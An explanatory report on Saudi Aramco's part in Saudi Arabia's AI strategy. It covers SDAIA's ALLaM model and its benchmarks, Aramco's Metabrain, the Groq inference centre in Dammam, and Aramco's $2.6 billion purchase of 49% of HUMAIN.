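# Saudi Aramco's Role in Saudi Arabia's National AI and Computing Strategy

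## Vision 2030, the national AI strategy and the Arabic model ALLaM

Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil company, has in recent years also taken part in the kingdom's effort to build an artificial intelligence industry. It has trained its own AI models and planned a data centre with the US chip company Groq. Since 1 November 2026, it has also owned 49% of HUMAIN, the national AI company. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, owns the other 51%. Some of HUMAIN's work began under a Saudi government authority that wrote a national AI strategy in 2020 and then built an Arabic language model called ALLaM.

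### Vision 2030 and the ownership of Aramco

The Saudi government launched Vision 2030 in 2016 to make the economy less dependent on oil. Nair, Martin and Ludlow explained in *Saudi Arabia plans $100 billion AI powerhouse to rival UAE tech hub* (Bloomberg, November 2024) that the programme includes AI as a possible source of new revenue. They also noted that the government expected years of budget deficits and was cutting funds for Neom, the new city that is the programme's best-known project.

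Saudi Arabia wants to depend less on Aramco, but it relies on the company to fund a large part of that change. The state controls Aramco and collects taxes, royalties and dividends from it. After a share sale in June 2024, the state held about 81.5% of Aramco directly and PIF and its subsidiaries held about 16%, leaving public shareholders with roughly 2.5%. A deal between Aramco and PIF is therefore mostly a deal between two entities with the same owner, although Aramco's outside shareholders have a small stake in the outcome.

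During training, software adjusts a language model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well across a huge body of writing. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both need compute, or processing capacity, which mostly comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that Nvidia and AMD sell. Training takes a very large block of compute for each new version. The cost of inference grows with the number of users, and speed matters more than in training because users are waiting for answers.

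Sovereign AI means models and data centres that a state owns, hosts or controls within its own jurisdiction. It appeals to states because it gives foreign companies and governments less power to cut off the service or access the data. Sovereignty is a matter of degree, since a country can own a data centre and still rely on imported chips.

### SDAIA and the strategy of 2020

King Salman created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) in 2019, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. SDAIA combines data management, regulation and AI development through three bodies. The National Information Center holds the government's data and analyzes it for policymakers. The National Data Management Office writes data rules and checks that agencies follow them. The National Center for AI does research and builds AI systems, including ALLaM.

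SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) set these goals for 2030:

| Area | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Basic data and AI literacy | About 40% of the workforce |
| Specialists and experts | About 15,000 specialists and 5,000 experts |
| Foreign direct investment | About SAR 30 billion in total |
| Local investment | About SAR 45 billion in total |
| Start-ups | About 300 |
| Open data | Top 10 countries |
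| Peer-reviewed publications | Top 20 countries |

The two investment targets add up to SAR 75 billion, or $20 billion. SDAIA's list omits the goal that the press repeats most often, which is to rank among the top 15 nations in AI by 2030. The National's *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI* reported that goal from the launch in Riyadh. Whether the country meets it will be hard to judge because the goal isn't tied to a named index.

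SDAIA's 2020 strategy also set out three stages. The kingdom would meet national priorities by 2025, build an advantage in a few niche areas by 2030, and only then become a leading economy "utilizing and exporting Data & AI", a stage for which SDAIA expected to need a new strategy. Nair and colleagues described the same sequence four years later. By exports, SDAIA meant products and services that use data and AI, and the strategy has no target for data centres, chips or electricity. The idea of selling raw computing power to foreigners came later. HUMAIN now plans to do so by the gigawatt, ahead of the strategy's original timetable for exports.

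The strategy also does not name Aramco. Energy is one of its five priority sectors, along with education, government, healthcare and mobility, and the goals for energy are more capacity, better efficiency and new adjacent industries. This suggests that an oil company would be a user of AI, and nothing in the strategy indicates that one would own half of the national AI developer.

The kingdom's progress is hard to establish because the figures published since then mostly measure other things. The World Bank put Saudi Arabia among the top 10 countries for private AI investment, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among world’s top 10 for private AI investment* (2026). That is a good sign for the investment goal, but a rank doesn't give the amount invested, and SDAIA's target is a running total that includes government money. In *Saudi Arabia’s Intelligent Era*, the communications ministry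 (MCIT) reports that more than $14.9 billion of investment was announced at LEAP 2025, a technology conference in Riyadh. That equals about three quarters of the ten-year target, but it covers "emerging technologies" as well as AI and counts announcements rather than spending.

The 2020 strategy appears to be still in force. In 2025 Oxford Business Group's *Smart moves* treated it as the document governing Saudi AI policy and gave its targets as current, including the $20 billion, the 20,000 specialists and the top-15 rank. The activity around it has changed, above all with the arrival of large language models, which were not foreseen in the strategy.

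### How SDAIA built ALLaM

SDAIA first offered ALLaM to businesses in May 2024, through IBM's platform (IBM, 2024). Two months later, *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) described how SDAIA's engineers had trained four models. Three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, started from Llama 2, a mainly English model whose weights the US company Meta had released. The engineers trained the fourth, also with 7 billion parameters, from scratch.

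Starting from Llama 2 saved a great deal of compute, but its vocabulary was poorly suited to Arabic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. Llama 2's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, often broke Arabic words into single letters or even raw bytes. Arabic text therefore took more tokens to train on and to generate. The model could also take in less Arabic at once, because that limit is a fixed number of tokens.

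The engineers therefore trained a second tokenizer on Arabic alone and added to Llama 2's vocabulary every token it lacked. Each new token needed a vector, the row of numbers that represents it in the model. To get a starting vector, the engineers split the token into pieces with the old tokenizer and averaged the vectors that Llama 2 had already learned for those pieces. The model learned Arabic much faster this way than when the new vectors started with random values.

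ALLaM's developers had about 4 trillion tokens of English text but only 270 billion tokens of original Arabic, which came from websites, books, news, Wikipedia and transcripts. They doubled the Arabic by translating English books, web pages, encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers with their own translation system. They then tested six ratios of Arabic to English in short training runs, and 45% Arabic to 55% English did best across exam questions in the two languages. The full mixture came to 1.2 trillion tokens. They trained the two smaller Llama-based models on all of it and the largest on half as much.

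The large share of English text guards against catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. The translated text also helped prevent this and made training steadier. But half of the Arabic in the mixture was translated from English, which is a little awkward for a project that Bari and colleagues justified by the risk of cultural homogenisation.

The team trained its from-scratch model on 4 trillion tokens of English, then on the bilingual mixture. In small trials, starting with both languages together had sometimes weakened the model's English or slowed its learning of both. All the training took about 5 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 128 to 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to running all 1,024 non-stop for about 200 days.

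After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the team tuned the models in two rounds. In the first, the models learned from examples of instructions with good responses. The team began with 12 million examples, then halved the set with stricter quality checks. A 13-billion-parameter model performed about equally well when trained on either set. For the second round, the team collected 25,854 prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and had people check the accepted ones. They used the models to generate more rejected answers, which brought the set to about 245,000. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the accepted answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. During early experiments in this round, quality suffered when as little as 0.1% of the data was bad.

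The main test was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, in a version written in Arabic, a version translated into Arabic and the English original. Bari and colleagues reported these percentages of correct answers (Jais is a rival Arabic model from Abu Dhabi):

| Model | Written in Arabic | Translated into Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 70B | 75.9 | 62.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.8 | 32.9 | 61.2 |
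| Llama 3 70B | 36.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 |
| Jais 30B v3 | 62.4 | 30.2 | 57.6 |

The gain over Llama 2 is large in every column and is more certain than the lead over Llama 3. Llama 3 70B scored 36.3 on the questions written in Arabic, well below the 54.0 that the smaller Llama 3 8B scored on the same test. This looks more like a fault in the test run than ignorance of Arabic. On the translated questions, ALLaM led Llama 3 by two points. The Jais score of 30.2 may also reflect a faulty run, since an older and smaller Jais model scored 41.4. In a comparison that did not use exam questions, people judged answers side by side and ranked ALLaM 13B level with Command R+, a larger model from the Canadian company Cohere, and behind only GPT-4.

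### From SDAIA to HUMAIN

When PIF launched HUMAIN in May 2025, HUMAIN took over the ALLaM name and development work, in collaboration with SDAIA (Middle East AI News, *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*). Three months later it released HUMAIN Chat, a consumer app that runs on a new 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM and is hosted in the kingdom (HUMAIN, 2025). ALLaM 34B is the best documented of the later versions. In August 2026, HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, still listed ALLaM among the company's models (Arab News, *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships*, 2026).

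Accounts differ on where the 34B model came from. Middle East AI News described it as trained from scratch under HUMAIN, while Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, listed it as one of SDAIA's models that HUMAIN adopted. HUMAIN wrote both that the model "builds on" SDAIA's earlier releases and that HUMAIN's own team built it from the ground up. The model most likely came from a new training run that drew on SDAIA's data and experience, since SDAIA's 2024 paper does not include a 34B model.

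HUMAIN called ALLaM 34B the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world and cited a check by Cohere, without giving a score. Outside tests are more limited, and their results are more mixed. Nacar put 23 prompts to HUMAIN Chat five times each and had three other AI models grade the answers out of 5. Answers averaged 4.74 for formal Arabic and 4.21 for dialects. The app usually understood dialect but tended to reply in formal Arabic, and it sometimes answered a question in Riyadh's dialect with a weather report in English. It was weakest in Levantine and Moroccan Arabic. The test used few prompts and included no rival models, so its scores cannot show where ALLaM 34B ranks.

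AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) compared ALLaM 7B, the small open version, with a range of other open models in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, after removing faulty questions from 14 Arabic test sets. ALLaM averaged 56.5, close to the 57.9 of Jais-2 8B and well below the 65.8 of Jais-2 70B. It did poorly on a test of everyday Arab customs, scoring 35.8 against 69.0 for Jais-2 8B. This is odd for a model whose selling point is culture, but it matched the largest Jais model on another cultural test, so the style of question may partly explain the low score. The researchers work at an Abu Dhabi institute that develops competing models, but they published every model's answers for others to check. ALLaM did better on poetry in *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* (2026), where it ranked ahead of Qatar's Fanar and a Llama model, both before and after extra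 training.

The small open ALLaM model does less well against general-purpose American models. HUMAIN's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*, the model's public description, reports that it scored 67.8 on the MMLU questions written in Arabic, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 79.0. GPT-4o is surely far larger, so the gap doesn't imply poor engineering. But it does suggest that the case for a national Arabic model rests more on who controls it and where the data stays than on having the best Arabic available.

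SDAIA built the state's main language model, which a company has since taken over. SDAIA still does the policy work, including writing guidance for that company. It started on AI ethics principles in 2021 and issued them in 2022, according to its spokesman in Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026). In September 2026 it introduced a National AI Risk Management Framework. *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026) describes the framework as a common method for agencies and companies to identify, assess, treat and monitor the risks of AI.

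Aramco has no documented part in making ALLaM. Every author of the 2024 paper listed SDAIA as their employer. The long acknowledgements published by HUMAIN credit SDAIA with the funding and name engineers, project managers and human evaluators, but do not mention Aramco as a contributor or user. These documents do not establish whether Aramco's staff use ALLaM today. The only documented connection is ownership, which dates from November 2026. While SDAIA was building ALLaM, Aramco was training its own models.

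## Aramco's own AI models and the Groq data centre in Dammam

Aramco presented its own language model, Metabrain, at the LEAP conference in Riyadh in March 2024, two months before SDAIA first offered ALLaM to businesses. Aramco wanted a model specialised in the oil business, while SDAIA wanted a general one that was good at Arabic. At the same conference, the company's technology subsidiary, Aramco Digital, signed a memorandum with Groq to build a data centre for inference. The centre opened in Dammam, on the Gulf coast, less than a year later. There is little sign that the much larger expansion planned for 2025 took place.

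### Aramco Metabrain

Metabrain had 250 billion parameters at its launch, more than three times as many as the largest ALLaM model, and Aramco planned a version with 1 trillion. AGBI's *Aramco launches world’s first industrial AI model* (2024) reported that Aramco had trained it on 7 trillion data points from its 90-year history. Middle East AI News' *World's largest industrial LLM revealed!* gave the same number but described it as tokens of both public and company data. The second description is more plausible, since SDAIA had only about 4 trillion tokens of English text for ALLaM, and one company's archive is unlikely to hold more. It's unclear how much of the text came from Aramco's own records, the part that would set Metabrain apart from a general-purpose model.

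Aramco's chief executive, Nasser (2024), said in his launch speech, *LEAP24*, that Metabrain was already helping to plan wells. It analysed drilling plans, geological data and the times and costs of past drilling, then recommended options. Aramco also expected it to forecast prices and market conditions for refined products. Nasser argued that a company with its own model could get the benefits of generative AI with less risk. He didn't list the risks, but an obvious one for an oil company is sending confidential geological data to an outside provider.

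Aramco's staff used a smaller model than the one the company had announced. In June 2024, engineers told Fortune (2024) that they would begin using the trillion-parameter version later that year. In February 2025, Aramco's head of technology said that a 70-billion-parameter model was serving the business and that the larger one was still in development (Al-Khowaiter 2025, *Remarks by Ahmad O. Al-Khowaiter at LEAP 2025*). Using the smaller model may have been sensible, because it is cheaper to run and answers faster. Middle East AI News' *Aramco income hits $105B as AI & tech delivers $5.3B in value*, a 2026 article written with AI assistance, described a trillion-parameter Metabrain in use across the company. Aramco does not seem to have confirmed this.

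Al-Khowaiter also introduced Metabrain for Plants, a time series transformer that works with sensor readings instead of text. It has the same general design as a language model but learns how measurements such as temperature and pressure change over time. Aramco wanted it to help operators predict product quality and increase output without building a new model for each plant.

There appear to be no published test results for Metabrain. The claim that it was the "first" industrial language model at launch comes from Aramco itself, and *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), an academic survey, covers its size, data and uses but not its accuracy. *PetroBench* (2026), which compares language models on petroleum engineering, now offers a suitable public test. The models tested so far did worse on objective questions than on subjective ones, which suggests that they are weak on precise facts.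 Aramco's 90 years of company records ought to help Metabrain most on the objective questions.

Aramco publishes estimates of how much it uses AI and what it gains. At LEAP 2026, Al-Khowaiter said that the company's in-house language models handled millions of requests a day and saved hundreds of thousands of working hours a year (Waters, *Aramco and AI*). That equals the work of roughly 100 to 450 full-time employees. It is also less than five seconds per request, so many requests probably come from other software rather than from people.

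Aramco put the value it gained from technology in 2025 at $5.3 billion and credited AI with nearly half, according to Arab News' *Aramco’s AI drives half of its $5.3bn in technology value* (2026). The AI share covers every kind of AI at the company, including systems for cybersecurity and equipment monitoring, and there is no separate figure for Metabrain.

In September 2024, Aramco announced that a new cluster of Nvidia GPUs was going into service for its Metabrain model. The model did not depend on the Groq project, whose chips could not have trained it.

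### How an LPU differs from a GPU

A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A GPU keeps the parameters in separate memory chips next to the processor, which hold a lot of data but are slower to read. Groq's language processing unit (LPU) chip keeps them in SRAM, a faster type of memory on the processor itself, so the processor spends less time waiting and each user gets an answer sooner.

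The drawback is that little SRAM fits on a chip. Even the LPU that Nvidia introduced in 2026 has only 500 megabytes (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Groq raises $650M to grow its cloud platform*). A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it would fill at least 140 of these chips. The chips also have to stay synchronized, because data moves between them more slowly when the clocks that set their pace drift apart.

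A GPU can partly make up for its slower memory by serving many users at once, because it can read a parameter once and apply it to all their requests. This lowers the cost per token but does less to speed up any single answer. Training benefits even more because the text is available in advance and the chips can process it in large batches. Training also needs memory for intermediate results and adjustments to each parameter. LPUs therefore suit inference much better than training.

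### The plan for Dammam

Groq and Aramco Digital announced their partnership on 12 September 2024, during the Global AI Summit in Riyadh. According to Groq (2024), they planned to build the world's largest inference data centre and sell its capacity through nawat, Aramco Digital's online marketplace. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and chief executive at the time, said that the centre would start with 19,000 LPUs by the end of the year and might grow to 200,000. In The Decoder's *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia*, he added that Aramco would pay for the project and put the cost between $100 million and $1 billion. He liked the site for its cheap energy, available land and location, from which data could reach four billion people within a tenth of a second.

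Saudi Gazette's *Aramco Digital, Groq Partner to build world's largest AI Inferencing Data Center* (2024) reported that the companies planned to process 5.28 million tokens a second by the end of 2024 and 53 million by 2025. The first target is about 456 billion tokens a day, or 278 a second for each of the 19,000 chips. The second is 265 a second per chip if it refers to the 200,000 chips, for which Ross gave no date. The rates per chip are similar, so Groq probably calculated both targets from the number of chips.

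Groq's press release from the same day gave much lower numbers: billions of tokens a day by the end of 2024 and hundreds of billions by 2025. Most likely, these were forecasts of customer traffic, while the rates per second were the equipment's maximum capacity. If so, Groq expected much of that capacity to go unused at first.

Other targets were more ambitious. Ross promised at least 25 million tokens a second by the end of March 2025, which would have taken about 90,000 LPUs, and the partners spoke of an eventual billion a second. Groq's chief revenue officer, Ian Andrew, later estimated that the Saudi sites would have "probably over 3.5 million LPUs over the course of 2025", in Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia to be global kingpin of AI grunt work*. He called this a rough calculation, and it looks as though he started from the billion-token target:

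| Planned stage | LPUs | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per LPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 19,000 | 5.28 million | 278 |
| 2025 | 200,000 | 53 million | 265 |
| Possible expansion | 3.5 million | 1 billion | 286 |

The largest figure, 3.5 million chips, was never realistic for 2025. Groq had a Saudi commitment of $1.5 billion by then, or about $430 per chip, including racks, buildings and power supply. If Ross's estimate of the project's cost covered the first 19,000 LPUs, they cost more than $5,000 each.

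### The opening and the $1.5 billion

Groq shipped the equipment to Saudi Arabia in the second half of December 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *Groq LPUs ship to Saudi to build world’s largest AI infrastructure cluster*. The shipment filled several Boeing 747s. Groq said that installation took eight days and that operations began the same month, although teams from both companies kept working on the systems through the holidays. The chips needed US export licences, and Groq told Reuters that it had obtained them, according to The Star's *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025).

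Ross announced the opening at LEAP on 10 February 2025, with 19,000 LPUs running. Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025) described it as the largest inference centre in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, a smaller claim than the "world's largest" of September 2024. Al-Khowaiter said at the conference that Aramco and Groq had delivered on time and on budget. The number of chips and the December start support the claim that they delivered on time. Neither company appears to have published the budget or a measured token rate.

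Dammam became part of GroqCloud, the service through which Groq rents out its chips over the internet. Andrew said the data centre had customers in Europe, North Africa and West Asia as well as the Gulf, because the system tends to send each request to a nearby data centre. Dammam is therefore an early example of Saudi Arabia selling computing power to foreigners. He also said that Saudi officials and companies wanted to use AI without their data leaving the country. ALLaM was one of the models that Groq ran live at the opening. Amrik Sangha, a lawyer who advises companies building data centres in the Gulf, doubted that the region had capacity to spare for Europe and Africa while it was still trying to meet local demand.

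The opening came with the $1.5 billion commitment for further expansion, and accounts differ on who made it. Groq's *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025) credited "the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia". MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Its Position as a Regional and Global Hub* (2025) listed an investment announced by Groq and Aramco Digital, and Middle East AI News described the money as coming from both Aramco and Groq. Computer Weekly wrote that Aramco had pledged the whole sum. Andrew told the magazine that the $1.5 billion was in addition to what Groq had already spent on the first cluster.

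Aramco, acting through Aramco Digital, most likely made the commitment. Ross had already said that it would fund the project, and "the Kingdom" is a loose but natural way to describe a state-controlled company. The ministry's wording is also consistent with this, since it names the two companies that announced the deal without saying how they would divide the cost. But the contract is not public, so Aramco's exact share remains uncertain, as does the amount it eventually paid.

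The money was for Groq's equipment and services, not for shares in Groq. A delay would therefore reduce Groq's revenue, and Aramco was free to buy from other suppliers. Aramco had already made a deal in 2024 with Cerebras, another US chip company, whose systems it planned to use for training as well as inference.

### Delays and Nvidia's licence

Groq expected to receive the $1.5 billion during 2025. By July it had cut its revenue forecast for the year from more than $2 billion to about $500 million. People familiar with the company said that much of the missing revenue would arrive in 2026, and Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round* suggested that the cause was a shortage of data centre capacity. Groq's chief operating officer responded that there might have been a misunderstanding about the figures.

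Industry sources also thought the Saudi order had probably been delayed, according to TrendForce's *Groq Cuts 2025 Revenue Projection by USD 1.5B* (2025). Saudi Arabia had begun importing Nvidia and AMD chips after its agreement with Groq, and these needed space in the same data centres. The two explanations are compatible, because Groq could not install LPUs without space for them. The cut was also about as large as the Saudi commitment, which fits a delay to the order but doesn't prove one, since Groq had other customers and sites.

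Saudi Arabia kept working with Groq. In May 2025, Groq announced that HUMAIN had named it an official inference provider. The communications minister met Ross that October to discuss closer cooperation, according to MCIT's *Minister of communications Meets with Groq Founder and CEO* (2025). On 24 December, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's chip technology for a reported $20 billion. Ross and Groq's president, Sunny Madra, joined Nvidia, according to w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026). The licence is non-exclusive and Groq remained a separate company, but it lost the leaders who had negotiated with Saudi Arabia.

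Nvidia introduced its own version of the chip, the Groq 3 LPU, in March 2026. It works alongside GPUs and splits each model with them (Deutscher, 2026, *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding*). The GPUs handle attention, the part of the model that works out which earlier words matter for the next one. The LPUs handle the feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training. Nvidia announced in August that the system was in full production, so a Saudi buyer can now get GPUs and LPUs from the same supplier.

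Groq kept its data centres and software and now focuses on renting out computing power (Dina, 2026, *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*). It raised $1 billion in two rounds in 2026. The second round valued it at $3.5 billion, about half its earlier valuation of $6.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation*).

### What runs in Dammam now

Groq most likely still operates the Dammam cluster as part of GroqCloud. When Ross left, he said the service would continue without interruption, and in August 2026 Groq (2026) listed the Middle East among the regions where it runs its 13 data centres. That announcement did not mention Dammam or its chip count. The most recent count with a clear source is 19,000 LPUs in February 2025, and there is no published evidence that the cluster grew to 200,000. It is also unclear who owns the equipment and whether Groq has installed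 any of Nvidia's new LPUs there.

HUMAIN has probably used the cluster too. In August 2025 it announced that it was running OpenAI's open models with Groq in its own Saudi data centres (Grey, *HUMAIN’s sovereign data centers and Groq to deliver OpenAI’S new models*). But HUMAIN had only just broken ground on its first data centres that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025), so the models must have been running on existing equipment, most likely Groq's LPUs in Dammam. One of HUMAIN's new sites is also in Dammam, but it is a separate project. Its planned initial capacity is up to 100 megawatts (MW), compared with 54 MW for Groq's whole network in August 2026.

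Traffic on that network gives a rough idea of how far the original plan got. In June 2026, Groq (2026) reported that its data centres were processing trillions of tokens a week. The first 19,000 LPUs in Dammam could have produced about 3 trillion a week if they had met their target and run continuously, and the target for 2025 works out at 32 trillion a week. Groq's customers worldwide were probably using far less capacity than the partners had planned to install in Saudi Arabia alone, although the network may also have had unused capacity.

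## How Aramco came to own 49% of HUMAIN

When the Dammam data centre opened in February 2025, three parts of the Saudi state were developing AI separately. SDAIA had ALLaM, Aramco had Metabrain and its agreement with Groq, and PIF owned a smaller developer, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI). By November 2026, HUMAIN had taken over ALLaM and SCAI, and Aramco had agreed to exchange cash and some of its AI assets for shares in HUMAIN. Reports of Project Transcendence, a plan to create a national AI company, had first appeared two years earlier.

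### Project Transcendence

In November 2024, Nair and colleagues reported, citing only unnamed sources, that Saudi Arabia was planning a state-backed AI company that might eventually invest $50 billion to $100 billion. The company would fund data centres and start-ups, recruit specialists to the kingdom and encourage foreign technology companies to invest there. Saudi officials had told others that they wanted a national champion at least as big as G42, Abu Dhabi's AI group.

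The model for the AI company was Alat, a manufacturing company that PIF had launched earlier that year with $100 billion in capital. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Alat, which looks for large international companies to invest alongside it. The sources said that the AI company might grow out of a $5 billion to $10 billion hub that PIF and Google were planning, which would work partly on Arabic AI models. They also said that the company might include several government bodies.

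Rumours of such a company had spread at an investment conference in Riyadh the week before, according to *Saudi government plans $100 billion AI and data infrastructure group* in Middle East AI News. The publication expected PIF to say nothing until it had settled the details and then to move quickly, as it had with Alat, which had a chief executive two weeks after its launch.

The government did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and it's unclear whether any official has since used the name in public. PIF and Aramco did not use the name when they announced their HUMAIN deal in October 2025 or when they closed it a year later.

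HUMAIN closely resembles the company that Bloomberg's sources described. PIF owns most of it, and it builds data centres, develops Arabic models and has drawn on several state bodies. Judging by these similarities, Project Transcendence was most likely an early version of the same plan, but some details fit poorly. HUMAIN started with ALLaM, SCAI and a chief executive from Aramco, and there is little sign that it grew out of the Google hub. Aramco's cash contribution is only about 3% to 5% of the $100 billion that Bloomberg reported. HUMAIN has other sources of money, but it would be a mistake to treat that figure as its budget.

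### The launch of HUMAIN

The crown prince launched HUMAIN on 12 May 2025 as a PIF company and became its chairman. He already chaired PIF and SDAIA, the authority that had built HUMAIN's main language model, ALLaM. Having the same chairman at all three probably made it easier to move ALLaM out of SDAIA.

Tareq Amin became HUMAIN's chief executive. He had previously run Aramco Digital, which Aramco formed in 2023, including when it made its agreement with Groq, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*. Aramco therefore lost the head of its AI business to HUMAIN well before agreeing to buy a stake in the company. HUMAIN named Groq as an inference provider in the month it launched, so Amin may have brought that relationship with him.

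PIF also combined its own AI businesses before Aramco joined. By October 2025 it had transferred its wholly owned subsidiary SCAI to HUMAIN. That left Aramco as the main state-controlled company with a large AI programme outside HUMAIN.

### From term sheet to closing

On 28 October 2025, PIF (2025) announced that it had signed a non-binding term sheet with Aramco. Aramco would acquire a "significant minority stake" in HUMAIN, PIF would keep the majority, and both would contribute AI assets, capabilities and staff. The deal still needed final agreements and regulatory approvals. The two sides did not announce a price or the size of the stake.

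A few days later, Aramco (2025) said in its third-quarter results that the planned stake would "further drive innovation" and advance its role in AI. It linked the plan to a wider strategy of using technology to find new commercial opportunities.

The deal took another year to close. On 1 November 2026, Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported that Aramco had acquired 49% and PIF had kept 51%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) includes the full joint announcement. Aramco holds its shares through a wholly owned subsidiary. Aramco is paying for them partly with money, roughly $2.6 billion (SAR 9.9 billion) over the course of 2026, and partly with "AI, compute, and digital assets".

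According to the announcement, the cash goes "from Aramco to HUMAIN", so HUMAIN most likely issued new shares to Aramco. If PIF had sold some of its own shares, it would have received the money, as it did in its largest earlier deal with Aramco, in 2020, when Aramco paid $69.1 billion for PIF's 70% stake in the chemicals company SABIC. PIF could spend that money on anything, whereas HUMAIN can use the new cash to build data centres.

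### Which assets moved

In their announcement, PIF and Aramco did not list the transferred assets or state their value. Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026), published two days later, also mentions a transfer of assets without naming them.

When the two sides signed the term sheet, the newsletter Middle East AI News suggested that Aramco might contribute Aramco Digital and the Groq cluster of 19,000 LPUs in Dammam, but noted that the companies had given no details. The cluster is a strong candidate because it is Aramco's best-known AI hardware, and "compute" presumably means hardware or the right to use it. But it's uncertain how much of the cluster Aramco owned. The Nvidia GPUs that Aramco installed for Metabrain are another possibility.

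Whether Aramco will transfer Metabrain to HUMAIN is harder to predict. HUMAIN could sell an industrial language model to other oil and chemical companies, and PIF and Aramco expect the deal to help Aramco make money from its existing AI assets. But Aramco wanted a model under its own control, so it might prefer to license Metabrain to HUMAIN or keep it in-house.

### What the price implies

The cash gives a minimum value for HUMAIN. If SAR 9.9 billion bought 49% of the company in new shares, the whole company was worth SAR 20.2 billion, or about $5.4 billion, after the cash went in. The transferred assets raise this figure because Aramco gave them up for the same 49%. Every $1 billion of assets adds about $2 billion to the implied value. The asset values in this table are hypothetical:

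| Value of Aramco's assets | Implied value of HUMAIN | Implied value of PIF's 51% |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $1 billion | $7.4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| $2 billion | $9.5 billion | $4.8 billion |
| $5 billion | $15.6 billion | $8.0 billion |

The last column shows what PIF's contribution would have to be worth for the exchange to be fair. PIF contributed HUMAIN as it stood, including ALLaM, SCAI, its data centre projects and its contracts with suppliers and customers. If Aramco's assets were worth $5 billion, Aramco in effect valued an 18-month-old company at $8 billion. These figures exclude any further cash Aramco may owe for its 49%. Later payments are possible because the announcement covers contributions "in 2026", and they would raise the implied value.

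None of these figures is a market price. The Saudi state controls both sides, and no outside investor bought shares on the same terms.

Aramco can easily afford the cash contribution. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $28.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua, and the contribution equals about 9% of that. *Aramco’s Q3 profit jumps 34.5% to $36.3bn* (Al-Kinani, 2026) reported a base dividend of $21.9 billion for the quarter, which leaves $6.3 billion. The HUMAIN contribution would take about two fifths of that remainder, though only once unless Aramco pays more later.

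Aramco reports under international accounting standards, which normally require the equity method for a stake of this size in a company that someone else controls. Under this method, Aramco would record its stake as a single asset and include 49% of HUMAIN's annual profit or loss in its own. If HUMAIN lost $1 billion, Aramco's profit would fall by $490 million. Aramco would not include HUMAIN's revenue or debts in its own totals.

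The same method generally applies to a joint venture, in which the owners must agree on the main decisions. PIF and Aramco will both oversee HUMAIN's growth plans, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026). That could mean Aramco can veto some decisions, or only that it has board seats.

### Who does what now

The deal left the main Saudi bodies with these roles:

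| Body | Role in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| SDAIA | Writes policy and guidance on data and AI, including the risk framework of September 2026 |
| Communications ministry (MCIT) | Works with HUMAIN on AI infrastructure and looks for partners and investors |
| PIF | Owns 51% of HUMAIN and keeps control |
| HUMAIN | Builds data centres, sells cloud services, develops ALLaM and makes applications |
| Aramco | Owns 49%, contributes cash and assets, and plans to use HUMAIN's services |

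The ministry's role comes from a partnership agreement with HUMAIN, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported at the start of September. The agreement also covers specialised studies and better coordination among the organisations involved, so they still need to coordinate after the merger.

This arrangement separates policy from business more clearly than before, when SDAIA both wrote the rules and built the main model. The separation is weaker at the top because the crown prince chairs both SDAIA and HUMAIN, so an SDAIA official who wanted to restrict HUMAIN could end up opposing their own chairman.

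### Aramco as a customer

Aramco expects to run industrial applications on HUMAIN's infrastructure. As a data centre company, HUMAIN needs customers that will use a lot of capacity for years, and Aramco has the money and the demand to do so. But PIF and Aramco did not announce how much capacity Aramco would buy or at what price, so it's too early to call Aramco an anchor customer.

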